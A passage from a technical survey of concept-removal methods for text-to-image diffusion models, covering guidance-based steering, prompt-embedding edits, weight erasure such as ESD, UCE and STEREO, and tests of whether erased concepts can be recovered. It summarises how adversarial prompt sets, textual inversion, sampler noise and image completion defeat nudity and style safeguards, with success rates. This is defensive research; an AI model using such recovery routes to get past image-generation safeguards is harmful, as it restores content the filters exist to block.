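Concept Removal Guidance (CRG), the method of Choi and colleagues, replaces the probability with a score for how much of the unwanted concept is present. They define concept presence as the expected value of log p(n|image) over the images that a prompt produces. After some algebra, and leaving out a constant, the contribution of one denoising step is proportional to

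‖e(x,c) − e(x)‖² − ‖e(x,c) − e(x,n)‖²

The score is positive when the prompted prediction is closer to the negative prompt's prediction than to the unprompted one. In the worked example, the prompt (1.0, 0.6) scores 1.36 − 0.80 = 0.56, and the unrelated prompt (1.0, 0) scores 1.00 − 1.64 = −0.64. Computing the score requires only predictions that the model can already make.

During generation, CRG averages this evidence over the steps already taken and adds a look-ahead term based on the clean image that the current prediction implies. If the total is at or below a threshold τ, the sampler uses the ordinary prompted prediction. Otherwise, CRG finds the smallest change to the prediction that would bring the total down to τ.

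The smallest change is easy to compute because the score is a linear function of the new prediction plus a constant. The acceptable predictions therefore lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the nearest one is found by moving perpendicular to that boundary. This projection moves the prediction in the same direction as negative guidance, with a weight that depends on how far the score exceeds the threshold. If τ is 0 and earlier steps are ignored, the worked example needs k = 0.56/(2 × 1.04), or about 0.27, which gives (0.95, 0.33). Choi and colleagues found that a stronger push worked better and multiplied the weight by 1.8 in their main experiments, which here gives (0.90, 0.12). The unrelated prompt stays at (1.0, 0).

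The tests of CRG tried to steer Stable Diffusion 1.4 away from nudity, using fixed sets of adversarial prompts from earlier work. The first six columns of the table show the percentage of attacks that succeeded, as judged by the NudeNet detector. RAB stands for Ring-A-Bell, which has three versions. The last two columns show results on 1,000 harmless captions. FID here compares each method's images with those of the unmodified model, so it measures how much the method changes images that needed no correction.

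| Method | RAB 16 | RAB 38 | RAB 77 | P4D | UnlearnAtk | MMA-Diff | CLIP ↑ | FID ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 92.6 | 92.6 | 89.5 | 85.4 | 65.5 | 94.9 | 31.10 | – |
| *Weights changed* | | | | | | | | |
| ESD | 2.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 15.2 | 29.6 | 24.2 | 31.39 | 53.39 |
| CA | 60.0 | 68.4 | 65.3 | 63.6 | 41.5 | 56.8 | 31.60 | 56.19 |
| MACE | 13.7 | 17.9 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 12.7 | 29.15 | 67.49 |
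| UCE | 15.8 | 11.6 | 15.8 | 29.8 | 12.0 | 36.4 | 30.14 | 63.30 |
| RECE | 8.4 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 37.7 | 15.5 | 69.5 | 30.87 | 58.40 |
| *Steering only* | | | | | | | | |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 95.6 | 93.6 | 92.6 | 90.7 | 68.3 | 94.5 | 30.83 | 57.09 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 92.6 | 92.6 | 85.3 | 91.4 | 58.5 | 91.3 | 30.11 | 58.49 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 78.9 | 80.0 | 68.5 | 78.8 | 50.7 | 88.5 | 29.31 | 62.59 |
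| SAFREE | 50.5 | 52.6 | 36.8 | 52.9 | 27.5 | 61.1 | 31.11 | 55.79 |
| TraSCE | 16.8 | 22.1 | 15.8 | 29.1 | 13.4 | 49.0 | 30.67 | 57.11 |
| STG | 32.6 | 30.5 | 27.4 | 33.1 | 31.7 | 58.4 | 29.53 | 65.37 |
| Negative prompting | 21.1 | 21.1 | 16.8 | 33.8 | 18.3 | 45.3 | 30.49 | 51.74 |
| DNG | 22.1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 22.5 | 18.3 | 13.9 | 30.79 | 55.97 |
| CRG | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 16.4 | 30.85 | 36.05 |

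TraSCE steers with gradients computed at each step, and STG uses an outside classifier. CRG has the lowest attack success rate on five of the six sets and changes harmless images least. It also does better than ESD, a fine-tuning method, on all six, so leaving the model's weights unchanged is not a disadvantage on these prompts. Plain negative prompting beats SAFREE and every setting of Safe Latent Diffusion on all six sets, even though it uses a crude fixed weight.

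Two details of the experiment favour CRG. First, Choi and colleagues chose the words of its negative prompt by scoring candidates on images made from P4D and MMA-Diff prompts, which are also test sets. When they used eight words generated by the language model Grok instead, CRG's attack success rate rose from 2.6% to 5.3% on P4D and from 16.4% to 27.1% on MMA-Diff. Second, they tuned DNG less aggressively for the table than they could have. A more aggressive setting lowered its attack success rate to 12.6% on P4D and 7.9% on MMA-Diff, with an FID of 57.25. With both changes, CRG still has the lower rate on P4D, but DNG has the lower rate on MMA-Diff.

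The threshold controls the trade-off between suppression and fidelity. Lowering τ from 45 to 0 cut attack success on MMA-Diff from 21.4% to 7.9%, but raised FID on harmless captions from 31.16 to 52.05, about the level of plain negative prompting. A threshold that works well for one model may not suit another. Choi and colleagues used 30 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 75 for the larger SDXL and 0 for Stable Diffusion 3.

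They also tried other models and targets. The next table gives the percentage of images that still showed the target.

| Target and test | Unmodified | Negative prompting | DNG | CRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, SDXL, P4D prompts | 74.8 | 20.5 | 14.6 | 6.0 |
| Nudity, Stable Diffusion 3, P4D prompts | 67.5 | 13.9 | 13.2 | 6.0 |
| Violence, Stable Diffusion 1.4, one Ring-A-Bell set | 99.2 | 76.0 | 39.2 | 29.6 |
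| Van Gogh's style, Stable Diffusion 1.4, human judges | 83.7 | 37.6 | 30.4 | 25.9 |
| Brad Pitt, SDXL, judged by Qwen3-VL | 95 | 70 | 55 | 25 |

CRG suppresses violence much less well than nudity, perhaps because a short list of words covers violence less completely. The Van Gogh result is better than it looks because the 30 participants had to choose one of five artists for each picture, so random guessing would give 20%. They recognised the other four artists about as often as before, although GPT-4o's accuracy on those artists fell from 90% to 78%. GPT-4o-mini detected Brad Pitt in none of the CRG images, but Qwen3-VL detected him in a quarter. CRG's advantage in fidelity mostly disappears on the two newer models. Its FID on SDXL was 44.77, compared with 44.81 for negative prompting.

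Suppressing nudity did little to suppress violence, which still appeared for about 90% of violent prompts. To suppress both, Choi and colleagues applied one projection after the other. With both projections, attack success was 25.6% on the violence set in the table and 4.6% on P4D, but FID rose to 43.15. Each image took 6.42 seconds to generate, compared with 4.80 when suppressing one concept and 3.20 for the unmodified model. Choi and colleagues also warn that prompts adapted to CRG could still bypass it.

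*Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) generates a group of candidate images together instead of correcting one image at a time. It trains a small classifier during the run to recognise the unwanted condition, then resamples the group, replacing candidates that show more of the condition with ones that show less. The samples approach the exact target distribution as computation increases, a guarantee that guidance with a hand-tuned weight lacks. However, few services would want to generate a group of images for every request.

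### Editing the prompt's representation

Another approach is to change the text vectors before the denoiser uses them. SAFREE, a 2025 method, collects the vectors of words for the unwanted concept and treats the space they span as a forbidden subspace. As Kil and colleagues summarise it, SAFREE finds the harmful tokens in the user's prompt and projects them so that they are orthogonal to this subspace. In general, if the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, such a projection replaces a token vector v with

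v − UUᵀv

For example, let the subspace be the direction (0.6, 0.8) and let v be (1.0, 0.5). The part of v along that direction has length 1.0, and subtracting it leaves (0.4, −0.3), which is perpendicular to the subspace. The token keeps whatever meaning it has outside the subspace. SAFREE also filters the image representation during generation, which makes it slower than plain negative prompting.

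SAFREE's weak results in the first table suggest a limit to this approach. Choi and colleagues point out that such similarity-based methods do not use the evidence that builds up in the image. If a prompt's wording is far from the listed words but still leads to the unwanted picture, the projection has little to remove. Better listed words help only somewhat, since attack success against SAFREE on P4D fell from 52.9% to 42.3% with CRG's negative prompt.

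*GrOCE* (Han, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph to try to cover related words. Each node is a word or token from the text encoder's vocabulary, and an edge joins two nodes if their vectors are similar enough. The required similarity varies with how crowded that part of the vocabulary is. To suppress "bear", GrOCE considers everything within two edges of that node. It spreads a score outwards from "bear", much as heat spreads, and takes the eight highest-scoring nodes as the target cluster, which might include "grizzly" and "panda".

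GrOCE then measures how strongly each token of the user's prompt aligns with the cluster, giving less weight to concepts further away in the graph. It deletes the tokens whose alignment exceeds a threshold and encodes the shortened prompt again. The denoiser runs normally. Preparing to suppress ten concepts took 1.73 seconds, whereas a fine-tuning method took more than 8,500.

In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, suppressing Snoopy with GrOCE lowered the CLIP score for "Snoopy" from 28.63 to 16.92. FID was exactly 0 for Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob and Pikachu, and also for other painters' styles when the target was Van Gogh. These zeros follow almost directly from the design, because if a prompt contains no token that GrOCE deletes, the model receives the original prompt and generates the original image. Han and colleagues nevertheless present them as evidence of precise erasure.

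A harder test would use concepts close to the target. A user who asks for a panda may well object if a rule about bears removes it. Prompts that describe a concept without naming it are also a problem, because GrOCE acts only on the prompt's tokens and does not check the image. The words "videogame, plumber" are enough to produce Mario, but they might not be close to his name in the graph. GrOCE improves on a list of banned words by finding some related words automatically, but it still depends on the prompt containing a word that reveals the concept.

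### Guidance from examples

Kil and colleagues argue that methods such as Safe Latent Diffusion fail partly because they represent a broad category with one direction. Violence, for instance, includes blood, weapons and brutal actions, which look different and appear in different parts of a picture. The average of their directions may not fit any of them well.

Example-Based Spatial Guidance uses an editable pack of examples. The pack divides a category into families and stores keywords, pictures, and safe alternatives for each, such as "clothed person" for "naked body". At each denoising step, the method measures the cosine similarity between the direction of the user's prompt and that of the whole category. In the two-number example, the similarity is about 0.67 for the prompt that contains the concept and 0.20 for the unrelated one. Guidance begins when the similarity passes a threshold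 and stays on for all later steps.

The method then uses attention maps to find the affected regions. One set of maps comes from the keywords and another from the example pictures, which can detect a concept that the prompt only implies. Each position in the latent goes to the family that matches it best. The correction for a family f, with strength s and mask M_f, is

s · M_f ⊙ (d_safe,f − d_harm,f)

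where both directions are differences from the unprompted prediction. Because the correction adds the safe direction as well as subtracting the harmful one, the model has something definite to draw in place of the unwanted content.

Kil and colleagues also changed how they scored the results, because NudeNet and similar detectors can classify meaningless noise as safe. They had the vision-language model Qwen3-VL sort images into safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe and not relevant, and its labels matched human labels 82.6% of the time. On one prompt set, none of the images from RECE, a weight-editing method, were fully unsafe, but 45.6% were not relevant. RECE's attack success rates in the CRG table may therefore be low partly because many of its images were ruined.

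Under this scoring, Example-Based Spatial Guidance produced acceptable images for 97.4% of the P4D prompts, compared with 70.9% for SAFREE and 25.2% for the unmodified model. On the MMA-Diffusion prompts, its rate was 84.2%. These rates count partly unsafe images as acceptable. Two fine-tuning methods changed harmless images less, with FIDs below 5 compared with 6.31 for Example-Based Spatial Guidance, but they let through more unsafe images. Choi and colleagues used a different judge and did not compare their method with Example-Based Spatial Guidance, so it isn't clear which of the two suppresses nudity better.

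Seven broader categories were harder to suppress. Kil and colleagues' method raised the average acceptable rate from 35.0% to 73.6%, compared with 57.6% for the next-best method, but its rate was only 46.7% for illegal activity and 58.3% for self-harm. When they suppressed all seven categories at once, the average was almost the same, at 73.1%, while SAFREE's dropped from 54.5% to 41.9%. This supports the idea of giving each region its own correction.

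Without the rule for when to start, the method's average acceptable rate fell to 63.8% and images followed their prompts less closely. The rate was 65.0% without the example pictures and 67.6% with a single averaged direction per category. Even these reduced versions beat the other steering methods. On Stable Diffusion 3, the full method reached 65.0%, compared with 41.2% for the unmodified model. Someone still has to build the pack and set the thresholds for each new concept.

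### Models that generate in a few steps

All these forms of guidance were easiest to develop on models that take dozens of small steps, but many newer models take between one and eight. Developers make these newer models by distillation, training a student model to reproduce in a few steps what a teacher model does in many. Often the student learns to imitate the teacher's guided predictions directly. It then runs without guidance, needs only one prediction per step, and has no input for a negative prompt.

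Applying ordinary negative prompts to such a model by force usually spoils the picture. Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized Attention Guidance*, explain this by rewriting guidance in terms of the clean image that each prediction implies:

x₀⁺ + φ(x₀⁺ − x₀⁻)

x₀⁺ comes from the ordinary prompt, x₀⁻ from the negative prompt, and φ is the strength. When steps are small, the two images share most of their structure, and later steps can repair errors. After one large step, the images may differ greatly, even in layout, so their difference no longer isolates the unwanted concept, and few steps remain to correct the result. Guo and Du illustrate this with a prompt for a capybara in a Canadian winter and the negative prompt "snow". In four steps, the model produced an oversaturated blend of the two prompts.

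The main alternative is to subtract inside the attention layers, before the two predictions have drifted apart. Let Z⁺ and Z⁻ be the outputs of an attention layer for the ordinary and negative prompts. Negative-Away Steer Attention (NASA), from Nguyen and colleagues, passes on

Z⁺ − φZ⁻

so both prompts act on the same developing image. This can push the layer's output far outside the range the model met in training. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Flux Schnell, a four-step model, it broke images even at low strength.

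Normalized Attention Guidance limits the damage by capping how much each vector can grow. It extrapolates to Z⁺ + φ(Z⁺ − Z⁻), then scales down any vector that has grown beyond a set multiple of its original size. For example, with a limit of 2.5, a vector that has grown fourfold is multiplied by 0.625. Finally, the method blends the result with Z⁺. On Flux Schnell, this raised the CLIP score from 31.4 to 32.0 and lowered FID from 25.47 to 24.46. But these measurements used the negative prompt "Low resolution, blurry", so they concern picture quality and give little evidence about whether the method removes a named object or style.

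Guo and Du tested named objects more directly with their method, Value Sign Flip. It places the tokens of both prompts in one attention operation and reverses the sign of the negative prompt's values:

softmax(Q(K⁺ ⊕ K⁻)ᵀ/√d) · (V⁺ ⊕ −αV⁻)

The symbol ⊕ joins two lists of tokens, and α sets the strength of the correction. The keys keep their sign, so a region where an umbrella is forming still matches "umbrella" in the negative prompt, but the match subtracts umbrella features instead of adding them. The correction's weight adapts to each region and step without a separate estimate. For example, the correction is strong in a region that gives 30% of its attention to the negative prompt and almost zero in one that gives it 2%.

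The test used 200 prompts, each paired with a part that is hard to leave out, such as the wheels of a bicycle, and the vision-language model Llama 4 Maverick judged the images. On a few-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, the unwanted part was absent from 19.5% of images with no negative guidance, 38.0% with NASA and 54.5% with Value Sign Flip. Normalized Attention Guidance reached 22.0%, or 32.0% after Guo and Du retuned it for this task. The prompts were difficult even for the original many-step model, which left the part out of 30.0% of images when given an ordinary negative prompt.

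Value Sign Flip's success came with drawbacks. Only 87.0% of its images still showed the main subject, compared with at least 97.0% for the other methods, and it sometimes removed neighbouring parts as well. It also had little effect on Flux Schnell, whose attention layers are arranged differently.

*PP-CFG* (He, Peng and colleagues, 2026) includes the negative prompt and the guidance strength as inputs during distillation, so support for negative prompts doesn't have to be added to the student afterward. A small added network adjusts each prompt's text vectors according to the guidance strength and the current step. The attention layers then subtract the negative response from the positive one, much as in NASA, but the student's weights have adapted to the subtraction. Each step needs only one pass through the main network.

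They trained a four-step video model and eight-step image models in this way. When they raised the guidance strength to 7, the video student's distance from its teacher was 373 on a measure similar to FID, compared with 605 for an ordinary distilled model. On 1,000 prompts that each named an element to remove, the students removed it more often than their teachers did. This test measured only whether the element was gone, not how well the rest of the scene was preserved.

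## Erasing a concept from an image model's weights

Concept erasure changes the model's weights, but the best-known erasure method uses negative guidance to produce its training signal. The model learns to output, for one particular prompt, the guided prediction that a sampler would otherwise have to compute at every step. This may remove the concept from the model, or the model may still be able to generate it from other inputs.

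### Negative guidance as a training target

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). Let e be the original model's noise prediction and e′ the altered model's. ESD trains the model until e′(x,c), its prediction for the target concept c, is close to

e(x) − k(e(x,c) − e(x))

ESD's training target is the prediction that negative guidance gives with an empty prompt and the concept as the negative prompt. In the two-number example, the model predicted (0, 0) without a prompt and (0.2, 1.0) for the name of the unwanted concept. With k = 1, ESD trains the model to predict (−0.2, −1.0) for that name.

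Training requires the concept's name but no pictures. At each update, the model being trained generates a partly denoised image from the name. A frozen copy of the original model then makes two noise predictions for that image, one with the name and one without, and the formula combines them into the target. After 1,000 updates, the developer can discard the frozen copy. *All but One* (2023) describes this setup as a student network that copies a negatively guided teacher.

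Ordinary guidance then strengthens the effect. If the unprompted prediction has stayed the same, a sampler with guidance weight w uses

e(x) − wk(e(x,c) − e(x))

At the common setting w = 7.5, a model trained with k = 1 moves away from the concept 7.5 times as strongly as the training target does.

There is a gap between the aim of ESD and its training. Gandikota and colleagues start from a distribution in which images of the concept are rarer whatever the prompt:

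p′(x) ∝ p(x)/p(c|x)^k

But the training loss applies the formula only to e′(x,c), the prediction for the concept's name. It doesn't require the unprompted prediction, or the prediction for a differently worded prompt, to change. Those predictions may shift anyway, since every prompt passes through the same weights.

The extent of the side effects depends on which weights the developer trains. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, which depend directly on the prompt. It removes Van Gogh's style when a prompt names him and mostly preserves other painters' styles. ESD-u changes all the other layers of the denoiser, which help to draw a car whether or not the prompt includes the word "car". It also weakens features of Van Gogh's style in many other styles. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for artists' styles and ESD-u for nudity, which often appears when the prompt doesn't ask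 for it.

In the first experiment, 13 participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that an image was by the same artist as five real works. Genuine works by the artist scored 3.85 on average, and Stable Diffusion's imitations scored 3.21. ESD-x, which trains negative guidance into the model's weights, worked better for named artists than methods that apply the guidance during image generation. It lowered the score to 1.12, compared with 2.00 for Safe Latent Diffusion and 2.22 for a negative prompt.

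On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, a detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and in 134 after the model's weights were edited with ESD-u. It found them in 417 images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, which its developers had retrained on data filtered to exclude explicit images. That retraining took about 150,000 GPU-hours but reduced nudity by less than 1,000 ESD updates did, most likely because the filter missed many explicit pictures.

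Objects were harder to erase. Across ten classes, a classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of images, down from 78.2%, but accuracy on the other nine also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing "French horn" cut its recognition rate to 0.4% but reduced accuracy on other objects by a third. After "church" was erased, the classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of images because the altered model left out crosses but still drew the building. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity removed from 83% to 92%, but the loss in accuracy on ordinary objects grew from 7% to 34%.

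Part of this damage may come from the target, which points away from the concept without pointing towards anything in particular. *All but One* notes that ESD tends to replace an erased concept with something unrelated. The SDD method avoids this by training the model to treat the name like an empty prompt, which amounts to setting k to 0. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) tentatively attributes the nudity that remains after ESD to the same target, since negative prompting and Safe Latent Diffusion had also struggled to reduce nudity.

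### Rewriting the cross-attention matrices

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, dispensed with training. Their method, UCE, rewrites the matrices that turn the prompt's text vectors into keys and values. For each such matrix W, it chooses the new matrix W′ that minimises

Σ_E ‖W′c_i − Wc_i*‖² + Σ_P ‖W′c_j − Wc_j‖²

E is the set of concepts to erase, and c_i* is the text vector of a substitute, such as "art" for an artist's name. P is a set of concepts to preserve. The expression is quadratic in W′, so the best matrix has an exact formula:

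W′ = (Σ_E Wc_i*c_iᵀ + Σ_P Wc_jc_jᵀ)(Σ_E c_ic_iᵀ + Σ_P c_jc_jᵀ)⁻¹

UCE changes what a name refers to in the model. Computing the edit takes less than a minute and requires no noise predictions. It leaves the layers that produce brushstrokes unchanged.

A simple case shows how far such an edit spreads. Suppose there is one target c, a vector of length 1, and replace the list of preserved concepts with a small general penalty on changing W. For any other text vector v, the result is approximately

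W′v ≈ Wv + (c·v)(Wc* − Wc)

The added term is the redirection from the name to its substitute, scaled by how far v extends in the direction of c. If v also has length 1, it receives about 90% of the redirection when its cosine similarity to c is 0.9, and 20% when the similarity is 0.2. The edit therefore barely affects a description whose vector has little similarity to c. But it also changes harmless concepts whose vectors are close to c, which is why UCE needs its list of preserved concepts.

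UCE can erase many names at once, up to a limit. Erasing 100 artists changed FID on ordinary captions from 14.49 to 15.09 and the CLIP score from 31.32 to 30.08. At 500 artists, FID rose to 72.40 and the CLIP score fell to 21.06, so the model had largely stopped following prompts. *Forget Many, Forget Right* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes such collapses to conflicts between edits whose text vectors overlap. Its method, ScaPre, penalises changes along the directions where many targets overlap. It also estimates how well each output of the matrix distinguishes target prompts from neutral ones, and concentrates the edit on the best of these outputs. ScaPre erases 50 concepts in 120 seconds, and can erase up to five times as many concepts as the best earlier method before image quality becomes unacceptable.

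A developer also has to choose which concepts to preserve, and can't list every related concept by hand. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) uses classifier-free guidance to search the model's vocabulary for words that lead to the target and for nearby words that should be preserved. It uses guidance only to plan the edit, not to generate images afterwards. Whether these methods work also depends on the model's architecture. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE works on any model whose cross-attention uses linear projections, including autoregressive ones.

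### Gradient ascent, task vectors and STEREO

Other methods are designed to make images of the concept less likely in general. One is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training. The developer collects captioned pictures of the target, adds noise to them, and updates the weights so that the model predicts that noise less accurately. Squared error has no upper limit, so the objective has no built-in stopping point, and continued training eventually damages everything the model generates. In practice, developers use very few updates.

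Task vectors reach a similar result by a detour. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, first fine-tune the model to produce the concept more often. They then subtract the resulting change from the original weights:

θ′ = θ − α(θ_ft − θ)

Here θ stands for the original weights, θ_ft for the fine-tuned weights and α for the strength of the edit. If fine-tuning raises one weight from 0.50 to 0.52 and α is 1.75, the edit sets that weight to 0.465.

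Pham and colleagues subtract a task vector because the subtraction doesn't refer to any prompt. They examined text vectors at various distances from "Van Gogh" and found that the unmodified model produced his style from many of them, some far from his name. ESD suppressed the style only for vectors close to his name. They then compared the approaches on a toy model of handwritten digits. Its prompts were points in an eight-dimensional space, small enough to search on a grid. After fine-tuning against the prompt for 0, other prompts still produced a 0 with high probability. Subtracting the task vector lowered that probability at every resolution of the grid.

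A large image model has no such grid, and a value of α chosen using only the concept's name may be too small. Pham and colleagues therefore collect a varied set of inputs that all produce the target and choose a strength that suppresses it for the whole set. They also use this set to select which weights to edit, because subtracting the vector from all the weights reduces the model's general ability more.

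*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) also trains against particular inputs but searches for them systematically. Its first stage, adversarial training, alternates between erasing the concept and finding inputs that bring it back. The second stage starts over and uses the collected inputs to erase the concept in a single round of fine-tuning, with related anchor concepts to limit the damage. *SuMa* (2025) confirms that STEREO, though it reduces image quality, withstands an input search that defeats several other robust methods.

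### Avoidance and destruction

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, proposed two explanations for why an erased model stops drawing its target. In guidance-based avoidance, the prompt no longer leads to the concept, but the model can still draw it. In destruction-based removal, images of the concept become unlikely whatever the prompt. Bayes' rule makes the difference clearer:

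p(x|c) ∝ p(x) · p(c|x)

Avoidance changes p(c|x), the link between image and name, while destruction lowers p(x) for images that contain the concept. An ordinary prompt doesn't reveal whether p(c|x) or p(x) is small, so Lu and colleagues tested altered versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in several other ways.

The researchers erased three painters' styles and ten objects, such as a church and a golf ball. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the object. It omits the styles because the researchers judged those by CLIP similarity. Textual Inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk are automated searches for an input that makes the altered model produce the target again. RECE is a closed-form method that repeats UCE-like edits against text vectors that still produce the target.

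| Method | Ordinary prompt | Textual Inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Added noise | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Inpainting | Other concepts ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | – | – | – | – | 78.0 | 78.0 | 77.7 | – |
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 21.9 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 69.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 69.1 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 13.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 68.2 | 71.7 |
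| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 27.7 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 68.5 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 66.8 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 63.8 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 61.7 | 52.2 |

With ordinary prompts, all seven methods look successful. The object appears in 4.4% of images with UCE and 0.6% with gradient ascent. After Textual Inversion, it appears in 71.2% with UCE, close to the unmodified model's rate of 78.0%, but still only 0.6% with gradient ascent. UCE left the drawing layers untouched, so its formula would predict this recovery. ESD-x recovers almost as fully. These results contradict the original ESD paper, which said that users couldn't circumvent the method even with access to the weights. Two of the researchers, Gandikota and Bau, had helped create ESD.

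Recovering a concept with Textual Inversion is imperfect evidence that the model retained it, because the method fits a new text vector to pictures of the target. It was designed to teach models new subjects, so some of the recovered information may come from those pictures. Measuring how much would require a comparison model that never saw a golf ball. UnlearnDiffAtk gives much lower recovery rates for UCE and ESD-x but a higher one for gradient ascent, so the measured rate depends heavily on the search method.

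The completion test evaluates the models without any search. The original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the altered model finishes the image. When the original model ran 10 steps, the model altered with UCE completed 62.1% of the objects recognisably, and the one altered with gradient ascent completed 3.2%. Every altered model received the same unfinished images, so the difference must come from the altered weights.

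In the inpainting test, the model fills a square hole covering about a fifth of a picture of the target. The classifier's results are of little use here because it judged the whole picture, including the four-fifths that the model hadn't drawn. CLIP similarity inside the hole, a more useful measure, was 29.5 for the unmodified model, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for the task vector, 24.8 for gradient ascent and 22.7 for STEREO. Although the task vector resisted input searches, the model edited with it filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

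The noise test adds extra randomness at each denoising step, which lets the sampler move further from its usual path. Its figures are the best of 24 attempts per prompt, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. But in a separate comparison, even an ordinary randomised sampler produced the target in 16.9% of images for UCE and 20.4% for ESD-x, while the deterministic sampler that developers usually test with almost never did. Users could therefore weaken an erasure unintentionally by choosing a different sampler.

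Lu and colleagues also tracked what the models drew in place of the target as they strengthened the edit. Models edited with gradient ascent or task vectors usually settled on one nearby substitute, while ESD gave varied pictures, much like those from an empty prompt. This fits the proposed explanations, since a model that still follows the name but can't draw the object should draw the closest thing it can. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance can occasionally produce a consistent substitute too.

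UCE and ESD-x fit the description of avoidance on every test, and gradient ascent comes closest to destruction. The other methods blur the line:

- STEREO withstands both input searches, but its rate rises from 3.2% to 21.2% when the original model runs ten steps instead of five.
- RECE looks strong against UnlearnDiffAtk, at 7.2%, and weak against Textual Inversion, at 58.2%.
- ESD-u falls between ESD-x and the task vector on most tests.
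- For some prompts, extra noise recovered a church from the gradient-ascent and STEREO models after both searches had failed.

It seems better to treat avoidance and destruction as two ends of a scale than as separate kinds of method. Lu and colleagues conclude on their project page that most existing techniques rely on avoidance.

Destroying a concept also harms a model's ability to draw unrelated ones. Models erased with gradient ascent and STEREO drew unrelated concepts correctly only 52.2% and 52.8% of the time, compared with 75.0% for UCE. A badly damaged model would resist every search because it could draw very little. That can't be the whole explanation here, because the gradient ascent model still drew other objects in about half of the images and the target in almost none. But these tests can't distinguish precise removal from general damage to nearby concepts. *To Erase, or Not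 to Erase* describes the same trade-off between robustness and usefulness as still typical of erasure methods in 2026.

### Training the unprompted prediction

ESD's training loss leaves out the unprompted prediction, and Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, included it. They first make pairs of pictures. One picture shows the target, and the other is an edited copy without it, such as a Van Gogh landscape redrawn as a realistic scene with the same layout. During training they add noise ε to the first picture, x₀, and train the model to recover the edited one, r. The required noise prediction is

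ε + √(ā_t/(1 − ā_t)) · (x₀ − r)

The model thus learns to treat any difference between the original picture and its edited copy as additional noise to remove. It learns this both with the picture's prompt and with an empty prompt. Another loss term keeps its predictions on the edited pictures unchanged.

The next table shows the percentage of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images that a style classifier attributed to Van Gogh. The third column gives the highest rate among six searches over prompts or text vectors. The fourth gives the rate for TINA+, a method for recovering the style from images in that style, without any text.

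| Method | Ordinary prompt | Worst of six text searches | Recovery without text | FID ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 76 | 96 | 76 | 14.0 |
| ESD | 2 | 32 | 60 | 14.5 |
| RECE | 18 | 64 | 72 | 13.8 |
| STEREO | 0 | 4 | 46 | 15.8 |
| VisualErase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.7 |

Most of the gain comes from training the unprompted prediction. When Xiang and colleagues trained only the prompted one, TINA+ still recovered the style in 66% of cases. Training only the unprompted one reduced this to 2%. Training both reduced it to 0% but raised FID to 22.0, which they then lowered by adding the term that protects other images. When they changed only the key and value matrices, which UCE edits, TINA+ still recovered the style in 46% of cases, even with the full training objective. Editing only the link between text and image was therefore not enough in this experiment.

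VisualErase also lowered text-free recovery of Taylor Swift's face to 6%, compared with 94% for STEREO, and recovery of nudity to 0%, compared with 47.5%. These strong results came with a small loss in image quality, which suggests that the trade-off Lu and colleagues observed isn't fixed. However, the tests covered only one artist, one celebrity and nudity on an old model, and the same researchers developed both VisualErase and TINA+.

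Even if the recovery rate were zero, the altered model would still differ from one never trained on Van Gogh's paintings. VisualErase trains the model to turn his pictures into realistic scenes and to leave realistic scenes unchanged. To do both, the network has to respond differently when his style is present in the noisy image, so some information about the style probably remains in the weights. Further training can also bring erased concepts back, which the tests don't check because they keep the altered weights fixed.

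### Steering a model after erasure

Since steering and erasure act at different points, a developer might expect to gain by using both. Shin, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that the gain is unreliable. The formulas suggest one reason. Negative guidance subtracts

k(e′(x,n) − e′(x))

If erasure has trained the model to treat the unwanted name n like an empty prompt, this difference is zero and the negative prompt does nothing. With ESD, the altered model's prediction for n already points away from the concept, so subtracting that prediction could push the image back towards what the user wanted to avoid. In the two-number example, a negative prompt with k = 0.6 would add (0.12, 0.6) to the prediction.

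Shin and colleagues used a different erasure method, DUO, which trains a model to prefer safe pictures to matching unsafe ones. The setting β controls how close the trained model stays to the original, so a lower β means heavier erasure. They added either Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) or SAFREE, the projection method from the previous section. The table gives the percentage of images that a detector judged safe, for 95 adversarial nudity prompts and 150 violence prompts.

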